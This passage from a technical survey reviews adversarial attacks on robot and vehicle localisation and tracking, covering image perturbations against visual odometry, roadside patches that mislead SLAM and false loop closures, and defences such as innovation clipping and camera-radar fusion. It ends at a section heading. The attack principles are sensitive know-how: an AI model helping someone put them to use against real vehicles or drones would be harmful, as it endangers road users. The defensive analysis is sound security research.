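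$$e_k = e_{k-1} + b_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i$$

In a Kalman-filter tracker, an old error shrinks once correct detections return. In visual odometry, correct later steps leave it unchanged.

### How a small heading error grows

Errors in rotation usually do more harm than errors in distance. If a robot's estimated heading is wrong by an angle $\theta$ and it drives straight for a distance $d$, its estimated position is off to the side by

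$$d\,\sin\theta$$

A heading error of 1 degree causes a sideways error of 1.7 metres after 100 metres of travel and 8.7 metres after 500. A single biased step can cause this, even if every later motion estimate is exact.

A bias that repeats is much worse. Suppose a car moves 1 metre per frame and the software adds a false left turn of 0.01 degrees in each frame. After 100 metres, the heading error is 1 degree and the sideways error is 0.9 metres. After a kilometre, they are 10 degrees and 87 metres. If the software instead overestimated every step by a centimetre, the error after a kilometre would be only 10 metres.

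The robot needs an outside reference, such as a GPS reading, a landmark or a match with a map, to remove the accumulated error. Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) software builds a map as the robot moves. When it recognises a place it has already mapped, an event called loop closure, it adjusts the estimated path so that both visits are at the same position. If the match is wrong, this adjustment moves the path to the wrong place.

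### Imperceptible changes to driving video

In *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022) attacked SC-Depth, a neural network that estimates a camera's motion from two consecutive images. They used two driving sequences from the KITTI dataset, with 1,591 and 1,201 test images. The attacker knew the network's weights and could change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ on a scale of 0 to 255.

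One attack was designed only to increase the network's error. The others were designed to produce a particular wrong answer: a turn in the opposite direction, backward motion, or a reversal of both rotation and translation. The table shows how many times larger each attack made the average error between consecutive frames. Each cell gives the results for sequences 09 and 10.

| Attack | $\epsilon$ | Translation error | Rotation error |
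|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 16 | 2.5×, 3.2× | 3.1×, 3.3× |
| Opposite turn | 1 | 1.2×, 2.4× | 5.1×, 4.7× |
| Opposite turn | 4 | 4.8×, 5.8× | 18.5×, 17.8× |
| Backward motion | 4 | 2.2×, 2.3× | 3.7×, 3.2× |
| Complete reversal | 4 | 1.5×, 3.1× | 8.4×, 7.8× |

Reversing the turn was the most damaging attack. At $\epsilon = 1$, the smallest possible change to an 8-bit pixel value, the estimated path contained loops that the car had not driven. At $\epsilon = 4$, the path looked nothing like the real route. Chawla and colleagues plot these paths but do not give the total position error in metres.

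Making the network output backward motion was harder. KITTI cars almost always drive forward, so the network probably had few examples of backward motion to learn from.

The attack perturbs both images in a pair. In continuous video, each frame belongs to two pairs, and the method appears to compute a separate perturbation for each pair. An attacker altering a live camera stream would need a single version of each frame that works in both pairs, which the study did not test.

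The researchers also ran the altered images through two other motion networks. The general attack had no effect on them, while the targeted attacks increased their drift but left the paths roughly the right shape. Errors in SC-Depth's companion network, which estimates distances to objects in the scene, grew by at most 4%. A robot could therefore misjudge its own motion while still estimating the distance to obstacles about as well as before.

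### A patch on a building

An attacker without access to the image stream has to put something in the scene. *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems* (Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, 2022) describes patches designed to attack TartanVO, another motion network. In a simulated city, the patch was a 30-metre square on the side of a building, about 50 metres from where the drone started. The researchers optimised the patch over whole flights, accounting for how it would look from each viewpoint.

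They also recorded a small real drone flying toward a screen indoors while a motion capture system measured its true path. They then digitally inserted the patch into the recorded images, so the drone never flew in front of the actual pattern.

Nemcovsky and colleagues report position error as a percentage of distance travelled. The table converts the results to metres. "New flights" are flights that the researchers did not use to design the patch.

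| Test | Average share of image | Distance | Error without patch | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, separate patch for each flight | 22.2% | 10 m | 2.6 m | 10.3 m |
| Simulation, one patch for all flights | 22.2% | 10 m | 2.6 m | 8.0 m |
| Simulation, new flights | 22.2% | 10 m | 2.6 m | 6.1 m |
| Simulation, new flights | 10.2% | 10 m | 2.6 m | 4.8 m |
| Simulation, new flights | 7.5% | 10 m | 2.6 m | 3.1 m |
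| Simulation, closed loop | varies | 45 m | 28.5 m | 32.0 m |
| Recorded video, separate patch for each flight | 8.8% | 1.56 m | 0.23 m | 0.53 m |
| Recorded video, new flights | 8.8% | 1.56 m | 0.23 m | 0.30 m |

A constant heading error of about 36 degrees would cause an error of 6.1 metres after 10 metres. Neither random patches nor scrambled versions of the successful patch increased the error, so the damage came from the pattern and not just its colours.

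The patch has to fill a large part of the image to add much error. When it filled 7.5% of the image, it added only half a metre to the error in simulation, and it added about 7 centimetres on new flights in the recorded video.

In the closed-loop test, a simple controller steered the drone using the estimated position. The drone's position was off by 28.5 metres without the patch, and the patch added another 3.5 metres. The error without the patch was already too large for practical use, so the test is weak evidence about usable navigation systems. TartanVO also received the true length of every step, so the patch could distort only direction and rotation. The drone had no inertial sensor or map that might have corrected the path.

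### Attacks on SLAM

A SLAM system has more ways to correct its errors. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (Gkeka, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested GCN-SLAM, which uses a neural network, GCNv2, to pick out distinctive points in each image. The rest of the system, taken from the widely used SLAM program ORB-SLAM2, matches the points between images, refines the camera positions and the map together (bundle adjustment), closes loops, and tries to recover its position in the map if tracking fails.

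Gkeka and colleagues tested an attacker with no access to GCNv2. They computed the perturbation by applying the fast gradient sign method to an ordinary image classifier, then added it to indoor video from the TUM dataset. The perturbation differs from frame to frame, so the distinctive points move irregularly and become harder to match.

The table gives the average position error and the share of frames for which the system found no position.

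| Sequence | No attack | $\epsilon = 0.05$ | $\epsilon = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| fr1_360 | 0.21 m, 0% | 0.30 m, 75.7% | 0.39 m, 75.8% |
| fr1_floor | 0.33 m, 14.0% | 0.35 m, 14.7% | 0.47 m, 26.8% |
| fr1_desk | 0.02 m, 0% | 0.03 m, 0% | 0.04 m, 0% |
| fr1_desk2 | 0.04 m, 0.2% | 0.06 m, 0% | 0.07 m, 0.6% |
| fr1_room | 0.16 m, 0% | 0.52 m, 0% | 0.63 m, 38.5% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as seems likely, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 is about 13 on the usual 0–255 scale. Most attacks meant to be imperceptible use a smaller $\epsilon$.

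For frames without a position, Gkeka and colleagues reused the last known one. The error in metres therefore depends partly on how far the camera moved after the system got lost, which is limited by the size of the room. A robot can detect a missing position and stop. The result for fr1_room at $\epsilon = 0.05$ is more worrying, because the error more than tripled while the system still reported a position for every frame.

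Altering only some of a video's frames can cause almost as much error as altering all of them. In one test on fr1_room, the researchers altered a frame only if the previous one had taken longer than average to process, a sign that the system was having difficulty. They altered 39% of the frames, and the average error was 0.61 metres. Much of the error appeared some time after the altered frames that caused it. When the researchers altered the depth images that GCN-SLAM also uses, the system found no position for any frame.

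Some of the results look erratic. When the researchers altered only the image regions containing objects, the weakest perturbation made the system lose track of its position in 91.9% of frames in fr1_desk2, while one ten times as strong caused no losses. Repeated runs might have shown how much of this was chance. The study also has no comparison with random noise of the same strength, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern matters.

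*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (2026) describes software that repeatedly halves a range of severities to find the one at which a SLAM system fails. This method works well if failures begin at one threshold, but it could give a misleading result for a sequence like fr1_desk2.

### Misleading a SLAM system from the roadside

A patch can also mislead SLAM software that finds distinctive points without a neural network. In *Adversary is on the Road* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the patch contains many nearly identical black and white dots, hidden in an ordinary advertisement. Each dot contrasts sharply with its surroundings, so the software selects it as a distinctive point. But because the dots look so alike, the software often matches a dot to the wrong one in the next image.

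SLAM programs normally discard matches that don't fit the motion of most other points. This removes scattered errors but can fail if enough false matches show the same motion. For example, if a patch has dots 20 pixels apart and the software matches many of them to the neighbour on the right, the whole patch appears to have moved an extra 20 pixels.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on ORB-SLAM2 and related systems, using driving datasets, a real vehicle and robots. They report localisation errors of up to 713% in relative terms. In a plotted KITTI example, the largest error appears to be 6.9 metres without the patch and 44.9 metres with it. The attacker did not need the victim's images or software settings, but had to film the route in advance with similar equipment.

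A moving picture in the camera's view can also create false motion. Visual odometry generally assumes that most of the scene stands still, so a picture that slides to the left can look like the camera turning to the right. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori used a patch with moving content in simulation and reported serious deviations. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks on vSLAM-Based Autonomous Drones*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) projected misleading video to divert drones that used ORB-SLAM3. Both results are early, one from a poster and the other from a work-in-progress paper.

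An attacker can also cause a false loop closure by making two places look alike. *SoK* (2022), a study of sensor spoofing against robotic vehicles, reports an experiment in which ORB-SLAM2 wrongly matched a T-junction to a straight stretch of road that it had mapped earlier. Loop closure, which normally removes drift, then moved the vehicle's estimated position to that road, creating a large error in one step.

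### Learned place recognition

Some robots find their position by looking up the most similar image in a database and using the location stored with it. Li and Shang (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation*, attacked a version of this method that compresses each image into a short code for quick comparison. A neural network turns the camera image into a long vector, and the software splits the vector into parts and replaces each part with the nearest entry from a short list. A small change to the image can move a part of the vector closer to a different entry and so change the code.

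A very small change to the image usually doesn't change which entry is nearest, so the gradient of that choice is almost always zero and can't guide the attack. Li and Shang replace the choice with probabilities that change smoothly. The attack then lowers the probability of the correct entry or distorts the whole set of probabilities. Li and Shang write that the attacker should minimise the cross-entropy between the original and altered probabilities, but this would make them more alike, so the sign is probably a mistake. They report that the attack substantially degrades retrieval, including in real robotic environments.

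Unlike drift in visual odometry, a wrong database match can move the estimated position across the entire map at once. If a filter combines the match with odometry, its gate may reject such a jump. A series of false matches that implied a plausible speed would be harder to reject, but the attacker would have to cause a match to a specific wrong place each time. The experiments in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation* (2025) mostly altered the vectors directly instead of the camera images, so they do not show whether an attacker could do this by perturbing the images.

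### Two drones and a ground robot

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani (2025), in *Multi-Robot Coordination with Adversarial Perception*, studied robots that combine odometry with detections of another robot. Two small quadrotors flew in a formation meant to keep them 0.9 metres apart, while each estimated its position relative to a wheeled robot on the ground. They exchanged estimates over Wi-Fi, and the attack affected only one quadrotor.

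Visual-inertial odometry, which combines a camera with motion sensors, gives a drone's speed and tilt but not its starting position or compass heading. Detections of the ground robot provide the missing reference. The software calculates the distance to the robot from its real width and the width of its bounding box. At a true distance of 2 metres, a box 15% too wide makes the robot appear 0.26 metres too close, and a box 15% too narrow makes it appear 0.35 metres too far away.

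A Kalman filter then combines these positions with the speed from odometry. It corrects the speed in every step but the position only when it has an acceptable detection. The measurement variance depends on the detector's confidence $c$:

$$R = 0.4\,(1-c) + 0.01$$

An attacker who raises the confidence of a false box therefore also increases the filter's gain. If $c$ rises from 0.80 to 0.88, the variance falls from 0.090 to 0.058 square metres.

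#### Observability when detections are missing

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani measure the effect of missing detections with the observability gramian, which shows how strongly the measurements depend on the state. They divide the trace of the gramian under attack by its trace without an attack. For one axis and $n$ steps of length $T$, the ratio is

$$\frac{n+\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} a_k\,(1+k^2T^2)}{2n+\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}k^2T^2}$$

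where $a_k$ is 1 if the filter has a detection in step $k$ and 0 if it does not. With 100 steps of 35 milliseconds, the expected ratio is about 0.83 when the attack hides 20% of the detections, 0.33 when it hides 80%, and 0.17 when it hides all of them.

The last value makes the situation look better than it is. Without any detections, the drone can still determine its speed, which keeps the ratio above zero, but the measurements contain no information about position. The gramian's smallest eigenvalue would show the problem clearly because it falls to zero in this case.

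False detections don't change the ratio, because it depends only on whether a measurement is available, correct or not. The ratio would therefore not reveal a steady drift.

#### What happened in flight

The researchers ran 16 experiments of 1,000 steps each, or about 35 seconds. In some, they hid the ground robot at random, either in individual steps or, apparently, in blocks of five. In others, they added ten false boxes around the real one, with corners displaced by up to a given percentage and confidence 10% higher. The table shows most of the results. The formation error is the root mean square difference between the intended and estimated offset between the drones, and the uncertainty is the size of the filter's covariance matrix summed over all steps.

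| Attack on one drone | Formation error | Total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 m | 41 |
| 20% of detections hidden, single steps | 0.08 m | 57 |
| 80% hidden, single steps | 0.10 m | 232 |
| 95% hidden, single steps | 0.62 m | 1,985 |
| 80% hidden, blocks | 0.12 m | 586 |
| 95% hidden, blocks | 0.32 m | 3,613 |
| False boxes, 15% | 0.12 m | 40 |
| False boxes, 30% | 0.20 m | 44 |
| False boxes, 45% | 0.25 m | 46 |
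| False boxes, 75% | 0.21 m | 46 |
| 20% hidden in blocks, plus five false boxes, 75% | 0.12 m | 103 |

The formation tolerated many missing detections. Even when the attack hid 80% of them, the error at most doubled, because the drone still had accurate speed readings and seldom went long without a detection. At 95%, the average gap between detections was 20 steps (0.7 seconds) when the attack hid steps one at a time, and would be about 3.5 seconds when it hid them in blocks of five. The attacked drone then hovered for longer and fell out of formation.

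Hiding detections also raised the filter's uncertainty, which could have served as a warning. False boxes increased the error two- to fourfold, but total uncertainty stayed between 3% below and 11% above its normal level. In the 30% test, the filter accepted a wrong box after about 11 seconds and the formation drifted badly. The extra boxes also raised the software's average time per step from 35 to 41 milliseconds.

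Boxes displaced by up to 75% caused slightly less error than those displaced by up to 45%, perhaps because more of them fell outside the gate. With only one flight per setting, both this difference and the larger error for single steps than for blocks at 95% may be due to chance.

Bahrami and Jafarnejadsani flew real drones, but they inserted the missing and false detections by hand instead of altering images. They also simulated the odometry with readings from a motion capture system, which made it far more accurate than camera odometry would be. Judging by the paper's notation, the error compares the intended formation with an estimate rather than with the drones' true positions, which may have been further off. The researchers credit their filter with reducing the damage, but they ran no experiment without it for comparison.

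### When other sensors can correct the error

Inertial sensors are most useful against sudden errors. If an altered image makes the camera appear to turn 1 degree in a thirtieth of a second, the apparent rate is 30 degrees per second, which would clearly differ from the gyroscope's reading. Inertial sensors can also cover short gaps without usable images. But position estimates from an accelerometer drift quickly, since a constant error of 0.05 metres per second squared causes a position error of 2.5 centimetres after one second and 2.5 metres after ten.

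A slow visual error is harder to catch. Gyroscopes have small errors that change over time, and a visual-inertial filter usually estimates them by comparison with the camera. The filter may therefore attribute a slow false rotation to gyroscope error and wrongly correct the gyroscope readings. *LBDU-VIO* (2026) reports a test of this kind, using a simple image distortion rather than an attack. Every 15 seconds, the images shifted sideways by up to 10 pixels over 5 seconds, equivalent to a false rotation of about 0.25 degrees per second. The typical orientation error was 1.4 degrees for a new filter that learns how sensor errors behave and 1.8 degrees for an older method.

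Landmarks and GPS can remove accumulated error after an attack has ended. In *DisorientLiDAR* (2025), an attack on a vehicle's laser scanner caused a half-metre position error, which GPS gradually corrected once the vehicle had left the affected area. In *Not Losing Your Way* (2026), D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues had a drone add its own visual markers to plain surroundings, which reduced position error by about 35% in flights without an attack. But an extra sensor can give an attacker another target. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, describes a GPS attack timed for moments when a false GPS signal can outweigh the more reliable sensors.

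The filter's uncertainty also affects whether a correct landmark helps. Suppose the estimated position is wrong by 1 metre and a landmark measurement has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the filter's own standard deviation is 1 metre, the innovation is about one standard deviation, the gain is 0.92, and the correction leaves an error of 8 centimetres. If false detections have reduced the filter's standard deviation to 0.1 metres, the same innovation is 3.2 standard deviations, and the drone study's gate of 2.45 would reject the landmark. Without a gate, the filter would correct only a tenth of the error.

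An overconfident filter can recover if the false detections stop, because its gate widens with every rejected measurement. If the attacker keeps supplying false detections close to the wrong estimate, the filter accepts them and its uncertainty stays low.

Particle filters, which many robots use to find their position on a map, can become overconfident in another way. A particle filter keeps many possible positions, called particles, and regularly replaces unlikely ones with copies of likely ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 particles are near the true position and 100 are at a place that looks similar. If an altered image makes the wrong place appear 50 times as likely as the true one, only about 150 particles remain near the true position after one update, and about four after the next. Once none remain, the filter cannot return to the true position unless it adds new particles at random. None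 of the image attacks described here targets a particle filter, so there is very little evidence on this method.

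## Tests of countermeasures

Researchers have tested defences inside the filter, in a separate check on its output, through another sensor, and in the software that approves each control command. The tests rarely used the same attack, so the defences' success rates are hard to compare.

### A limit on the filter's corrections

In tracker hijacking, one misplaced box can give a track a large false speed. Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Certifiable Security Patch for Object Tracking in Self-Driving Systems*, limit how far any single box can move the estimate. Their filter clips each innovation before multiplying it by the Kalman gain:

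$$\mathbf s_k=\hat{\mathbf s}_k+K_k\,\phi(\mathbf y_k),\qquad \phi(y_i)=\begin{cases}y_i & \text{if } |y_i|\le\delta_i\\ \mathrm{sign}(y_i)\,\delta_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $y_i$ is the innovation along axis $i$, and $\delta_i$ is the limit for that axis. To set the limit, the tracker stores recent innovations from all its tracks in a buffer and discards extreme values, so that an attacker cannot easily raise the limit by supplying large ones. It then fits a gamma distribution to the sizes of the rest and sets $\delta_i$ at the 95th percentile of that distribution. New values replace the oldest, so the limit follows changes in traffic.

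Pan and colleagues say the defence is necessary because a Kalman filter gives a detection more weight the further it lies from the prediction. This contradicts the standard formula in their appendix, where the weight (the gain) does not depend on the gap between detection and prediction (the innovation). In the worked example on filter theory, the estimated position moves 67% of the way to the detection whether the gap is 10 pixels or 30, so a larger gap produces a larger correction with the same weight.

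The filter's real weakness is that it never reduces the weight of an implausible detection. Clipping does reduce it, because above the limit the effective gain falls to $K\delta/|y|$. Clipping is therefore a reasonable remedy, although the diagnosis that motivated it is wrong.

Clipping helps most in trackers that match boxes by overlap. In the earlier hijacking example, a box 60 pixels wide could lie 32 pixels from the prediction and still match, and that shift added 11 pixels per frame to the estimated speed. If ordinary innovations have a standard deviation of 8.6 pixels, clipping limits each innovation to about 17 pixels, and the same shift adds only 5.9 pixels per frame. The next prediction is 17 pixels from the real box instead of nearly 33, so the tracker matches the real box again. Clipping would barely help a tracker with a gate of 2 standard deviations, which already rejects innovations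 above 17.3 pixels.

If the attacker also hides the vehicle after shifting its box, clipping may not preserve the track. After five hidden frames, the estimated position in this example is off by 41 pixels with clipping and 77 without it. Both errors are large enough to fail the overlap test.

### Results on recorded driving data

Pan and colleagues tested the defence on KITTI's 21 tracking recordings. In each attack, they moved the target's box sideways in one frame, as far as they could without the tracker losing the match, and then removed the box for up to five frames. They changed the boxes directly instead of altering the images.

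The table gives the results without and with clipping. Lost frames are the additional frames in which the target's track had no match.

| Tracker | Largest position error | Average position error | Average lost frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues' image tracker | 413 → 196 pixels | 30.9 → 25.7 pixels | 238 → 248 |
| Apollo, camera | 126 → 91 pixels | 37.2 → 27.1 pixels | 2.60 → 1.05 |
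| AB3DMOT, three-dimensional boxes | 1.71 → 0.58 m | 0.27 → 0.09 m | 49.0 → 47.5 |
| Apollo, lidar | 4.53 → 0.30 m | 0.79 → 0.05 m | 0.10 → 0.10 |

Pan and colleagues use 0.895 metres as the sideways error at which a vehicle on a local road appears to have left the road. The errors of both three-dimensional trackers stayed below this value, so by that measure no attack on them succeeded. The two camera trackers improved much less, with average errors falling by 17% and 27%.

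Clipping clearly reduced the number of lost frames only in Apollo's camera tracker. In the other three trackers, it kept the false track closer to the real vehicle but did little to restore the match. Pan and colleagues did not report the false speeds.

The attacker in these tests did not account for the clipping. An attacker who knew about it could shift the box in several frames instead of one. In the worked example, each clipped correction adds 5.9 pixels per frame to the estimated speed, so three in a row add nearly 18. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger attacker might get past the defence, for example by also controlling other vehicles' boxes or adding false ones.

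The choice of limit matters a great deal. The table shows what happened when Pan and colleagues varied the percentage of ordinary innovations that the limit is meant to leave unaffected. The MOTA scores are for tracking without an attack.

| Limit | AB3DMOT, largest error under attack | AB3DMOT, MOTA | Apollo lidar, largest error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.27 m | 0.863 | 0.96 m |
| 95% | 0.58 m | 0.854 | 0.30 m |
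| 90% | 0.42 m | 0.554 | 0.30 m |
| 85% | 0.17 m | 0.554 | 4.37 m |

With the limit at 95%, the defence barely reduces accuracy when there is no attack. Lowering the limit to 90% reduces AB3DMOT's score by 30 points, and at 85% Apollo's error under attack is nearly as large as with no defence. When the researchers stopped discarding extreme values from the buffer, Apollo's largest error rose to 55.6 metres, twelve times the figure with no defence. They don't explain this result, but it shows that a badly designed limit can be worse than none. They also chose the 95% limit using the same recordings on which they reported its success.

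With the defence, the lidar tracker also took 5 to 17 times as long to run on five recordings. On one of them, the time per frame rose from 2.2 to 34 milliseconds, not counting the detector. The prototype was unoptimised Python code, so a production system would probably slow down less.

### What the certificate covers

Pan and colleagues call the defence certified because they offer mathematical proofs of its effect. The attacker in the proofs may shift the target's box in a share $s$ of all frames and hide it in a share $h$, in any order. They give the largest deviation after $T$ frames as

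$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(e^{-\beta sT}\right)hT\quad\text{without clipping},\qquad \frac{\delta}{\beta}\,\Theta\!\left(e^{-\beta sT}\right)hT\quad\text{with it}$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the shift, $\beta$ is the rate at which the filter corrects old errors, and $\Theta$ means that the expression gives only the rate of growth. If the limit is a fifth of the shift, clipping reduces the deviation to a fifth.

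This is weaker than a guarantee that no attack can move the estimate by more than, say, half a metre, because a growth rate leaves out the constants an engineer would need to calculate a distance. Pan and colleagues say that a suitable limit keeps the deviation provably below the 0.895 metres, but the formulas do not give a value to compare with that figure.

The formulas also have problems. For any fixed share of shifted frames, the printed expression for the deviation without clipping tends to zero, because its exponential term shrinks faster than $T$ grows, but Pan and colleagues describe this deviation as growing without limit. The position error also keeps growing during hidden frames, because the filter makes no corrections, whereas in the proof old errors shrink during those frames.

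Another proof is meant to show that clipping has no effect on ordinary tracking. It depends on innovations above the limit being so rare that they contribute nothing, but the limit is designed to cut off 5% of all innovations. A tracker that follows ten objects along three axes at 30 frames per second would clip about 45 innovations every second without any attack. The experiments show that this clipping does little harm at the right setting, but the proof does not. The strongest evidence for the defence therefore comes from the tests on recordings.

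### When a real vehicle swerves

A vehicle that turns suddenly also produces large innovations. Pan and colleagues accept that the filter will clip some of them, but argue that the effect is negligible because correct detections keep arriving and the filter soon adapts.

Each correction can change the estimated speed by at most $k_{\dot u}\delta$, so the estimate adapts only if the vehicle turns gently enough. If the vehicle's speed along an axis changes by more than this limit in every frame, the estimate falls further and further behind.

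In the worked example, the gate is 17.3 pixels. If smooth traffic has lowered the limit to 8 pixels, a vehicle may then turn a corner, with its speed along one axis changing by 4 pixels per frame in every frame, or about 3 metres per second squared at the scale of the aerial video. An ordinary filter's prediction then falls about 12 pixels behind and stays there, well inside the gate.

With clipping, the filter can change its speed estimate by at most 2.8 pixels per frame in each update. Its prediction is 12 pixels behind the vehicle in the fourth frame, 17 in the fifth and 22 in the sixth, when the tracker rejects the vehicle's real detection. The tracker then loses a vehicle that it would have followed with the ordinary filter.

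The limit may not rise quickly enough to prevent this. All tracks share the same buffer, so one turning vehicle contributes only a few of the buffer's values, and the tracker may discard those as extreme. Pan and colleagues did not specifically test the defence on sudden manoeuvres.

### Alarms based on innovations and motion

An innovation can also trigger an alarm, but the alarm threshold must be much higher than a clipping limit. A tracker that follows ten objects at 30 frames per second makes about 1.1 million corrections an hour. To keep false alarms to about one an hour on a single axis with Gaussian noise, the threshold must be 4.9 standard deviations, or 42 pixels in the worked example. The overlap test for a 60-pixel box already rejects boxes more than 32 pixels away, so no box that the tracker accepts would trigger the alarm. A lower threshold would catch some of these boxes but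 also cause more false alarms, and it would still miss a steady drift.

Other checks use an object's motion over a longer period. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which uses a recurrent neural network to predict an object's class from the sequence of its bounding boxes alone. If the predicted class differs from the detector's label, the system reports an attack. For example, when the detector labels a car as a person, the bounding boxes still move and change shape like a car's.

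In real-world experiments with displayed and projected patches, PercepGuard detected 96% of attacks on average. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reported less favourable results from an independent comparison on 147 sequences in which cars appeared as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which falls with both missed attacks and false alarms, was 0.781. The paper's own defence, which places protective patches in the image, scored between 0.812 and 0.834.

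Xie and colleagues cite a false alarm rate of 5% for PercepGuard. If that rate applies separately to each tracked object, a scene with ten objects has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Attacks are also presumably rare. If one track in a thousand is under attack and PercepGuard detects 96% of those attacks, only about 2% of its alarms are real, so a car could not reasonably brake at every alarm.

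PercepGuard also has little basis for detecting an attack that changes an object's position but not its class, because a hijacked car's track still looks like a car's. In Xie and colleagues' tests, PercepGuard flagged one version of the umbrella attack only 2.8% of the time, less often than it raises false alarms on ordinary video. The attack shrinks the box around a person, which also happens when a person walks away from the camera.

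VOGUES is better suited to such attacks because it checks the position of the tracker's box. A separate network finds the parts of an object, such as a person's limbs, and VOGUES compares their location with the box, so a box that has moved away from the person would trigger an alarm. Xie and colleagues adapted VOGUES to drones that follow one person and found a relatively high alarm rate under attack. They attribute this to the attack not fooling the object detector consistently across frames and videos, so a more consistent attack might trigger fewer alarms. They had to train part of VOGUES themselves because its developers had not released the model.

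Some newer defences compare several images. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to find inconsistencies between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. This approach is suited to detecting attacks that alter one image stream. A pattern on a real object is harder to detect this way, because all the cameras record it and it stays on the object from frame to frame.

Two unrelated defences are called VisionGuard. In the first, Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (*VisionGuard*, 2020) compress an image and check whether the network's answer changes. A large change suggests a fragile perturbation. They tested this method on collections of single images, not on tracking. The second, a system for self-driving cars (*VisionGuard*, 2024), was tested against nine attacks in simulated and physical scenarios. Its developers published saved sensor data but could not provide the software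 that collected it, because the simulator they used was no longer maintained. Other researchers therefore cannot easily repeat the simulated tests with a new attack.

Few of these studies test the defence against an attacker who plans around it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) report that PhySense, another defence based on consistency, withstood such adaptive attacks. They tested it on driving datasets and in real drives.

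### Adding a second sensor

A radar or lidar gives the tracker measurements that a change to the camera image does not affect. How much this helps depends on how the software combines the sensors' data.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five neural networks that combine camera and radar data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate distances across the scene. The researchers, a different group from the one that attacked OpenPilot, used recordings from nuScenes and altered one sensor's data at a time.

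The eight camera attacks were seven kinds of blur and distortion from an added lens. In the three radar attacks, the researchers changed the measured distances, added false points or removed real ones. The table shows how much the detection score fell, or how many times larger the distance error became, under the strongest version of three of these attacks.

| Network | Camera: vertical motion blur | Radar: distances off by 200% | Radar: 70% of points removed |
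|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | −25% | −4% | −3% |
| CRN, detection score | −25% | −8% | −3% |
| RC-PDA, distance error | 2.2× to 2.7× | 1.2× | 1.04× |
| Cam&mmWave, distance error | 5.1× | 1.1× | 1.03× |
| DORN, distance error | 4.3× | 1.2× | 1.02× |

The range for RC-PDA reflects two sets of results in the study. All five networks depend mainly on the camera and use radar to supplement it. They filter radar points and give doubtful ones less weight, but have no comparable protection against a bad image. An intact radar therefore did little to make up for a damaged camera image.

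The detection results may understate the damage because the researchers altered images from only the front camera, one of six on the recording cars. RADIANT's score never fell below 0.270 and CRN's never fell below about 0.353 under any camera attack. The scores would hold up this way if the networks lost nearly everything in the front view but still detected objects in the other five.

Zhou and colleagues did not run a tracker, so their study does not show how many tracks broke, whether any moved to another object, or how quickly they recovered. One of the study's scores includes the speed error of detected objects, but they do not report that error separately. The attacks were general distortions rather than perturbations computed to produce a chosen error, and strong blur is plainly visible. The study therefore cannot show whether radar would keep a hijacked track from acquiring a false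 speed.

Radar can measure speed directly from the Doppler shift, but only along the line between the radar and the object. If a hijacked track makes a vehicle straight ahead appear to move sideways at 1 metre per second, the expected Doppler reading barely changes. Detecting the error would then require comparing the track with the radar's position measurements, which takes longer and depends on the tracker matching the radar points to the right track.

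Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should compare the sensors continuously. If the camera and radar give distances $d^c$ and $d^r$ with uncertainties $\sigma^c$ and $\sigma^r$, the disagreement is

$$e=\frac{|d^c-d^r|}{\sigma^c+\sigma^r+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A large value shows that something is wrong but not which sensor is at fault. To decide, the system could compare each sensor with a prediction from earlier frames. An attack that had already corrupted those frames might make the damaged sensor look more reliable. The researchers have not tested this proposal.

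Pan and colleagues found the opposite imbalance in Apollo, which combines camera and lidar. In the version they inspected, lidar detections largely determine how long Apollo keeps a track. A track that matches a camera box but no lidar box still counts as unmatched. This should limit what an attacker can do through the camera alone, but an attacker who controls the lidar detections does not need the camera. In a simulation, the researchers hijacked a track by falsifying only the lidar boxes, and Apollo braked hard for a car driving straight in the next lane.

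### Restricting commands to those that are safe for every possible state

*GUARDIAN* describes a defence that limits how the machine can act on the estimate, without changing it. At every step, the software calculates all the states that could be true given the image and the strongest assumed attack. It then checks that the planned command is safe in all of them.

The calculation starts from the image that arrived. If the attacker may change each input value by at most $\epsilon$, the original image must lie within $\epsilon$ of the received one. A verification program called CROWN encloses the neural network between two simpler functions and calculates the highest and lowest outputs that any such image could produce. The software then adds the network's ordinary error, $e$:

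$$\bar{\mathcal X}=[\text{lowest output}-e,\ \text{highest output}+e]$$

Before operation, engineers calculate a value $V(x)$ for every state $x$ on a grid. A state has $V(x)\ge0$ if some series of commands can keep the machine safe from there, whatever the permitted disturbances do. The calculation works backward in time:

$$V_k(x)=\min\Big(c(x),\ \max_u\min_d V_{k+1}\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big)$$

Here $c(x)$ is negative in unsafe states, $u$ is the command, $d$ is the disturbance, and $f$ gives the next state. The minimum over $d$ corresponds to the worst disturbance, and the maximum over $u$ corresponds to the best response to it.

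During operation, the software sends the planned command if the next state has $V\ge0$ for every state in $\bar{\mathcal X}$ and every disturbance. Otherwise, it sends the command whose worst-case result is best. Because the check covers every change up to $\epsilon$, knowing how the defence works doesn't help an attacker.

#### A simulated aircraft on a runway

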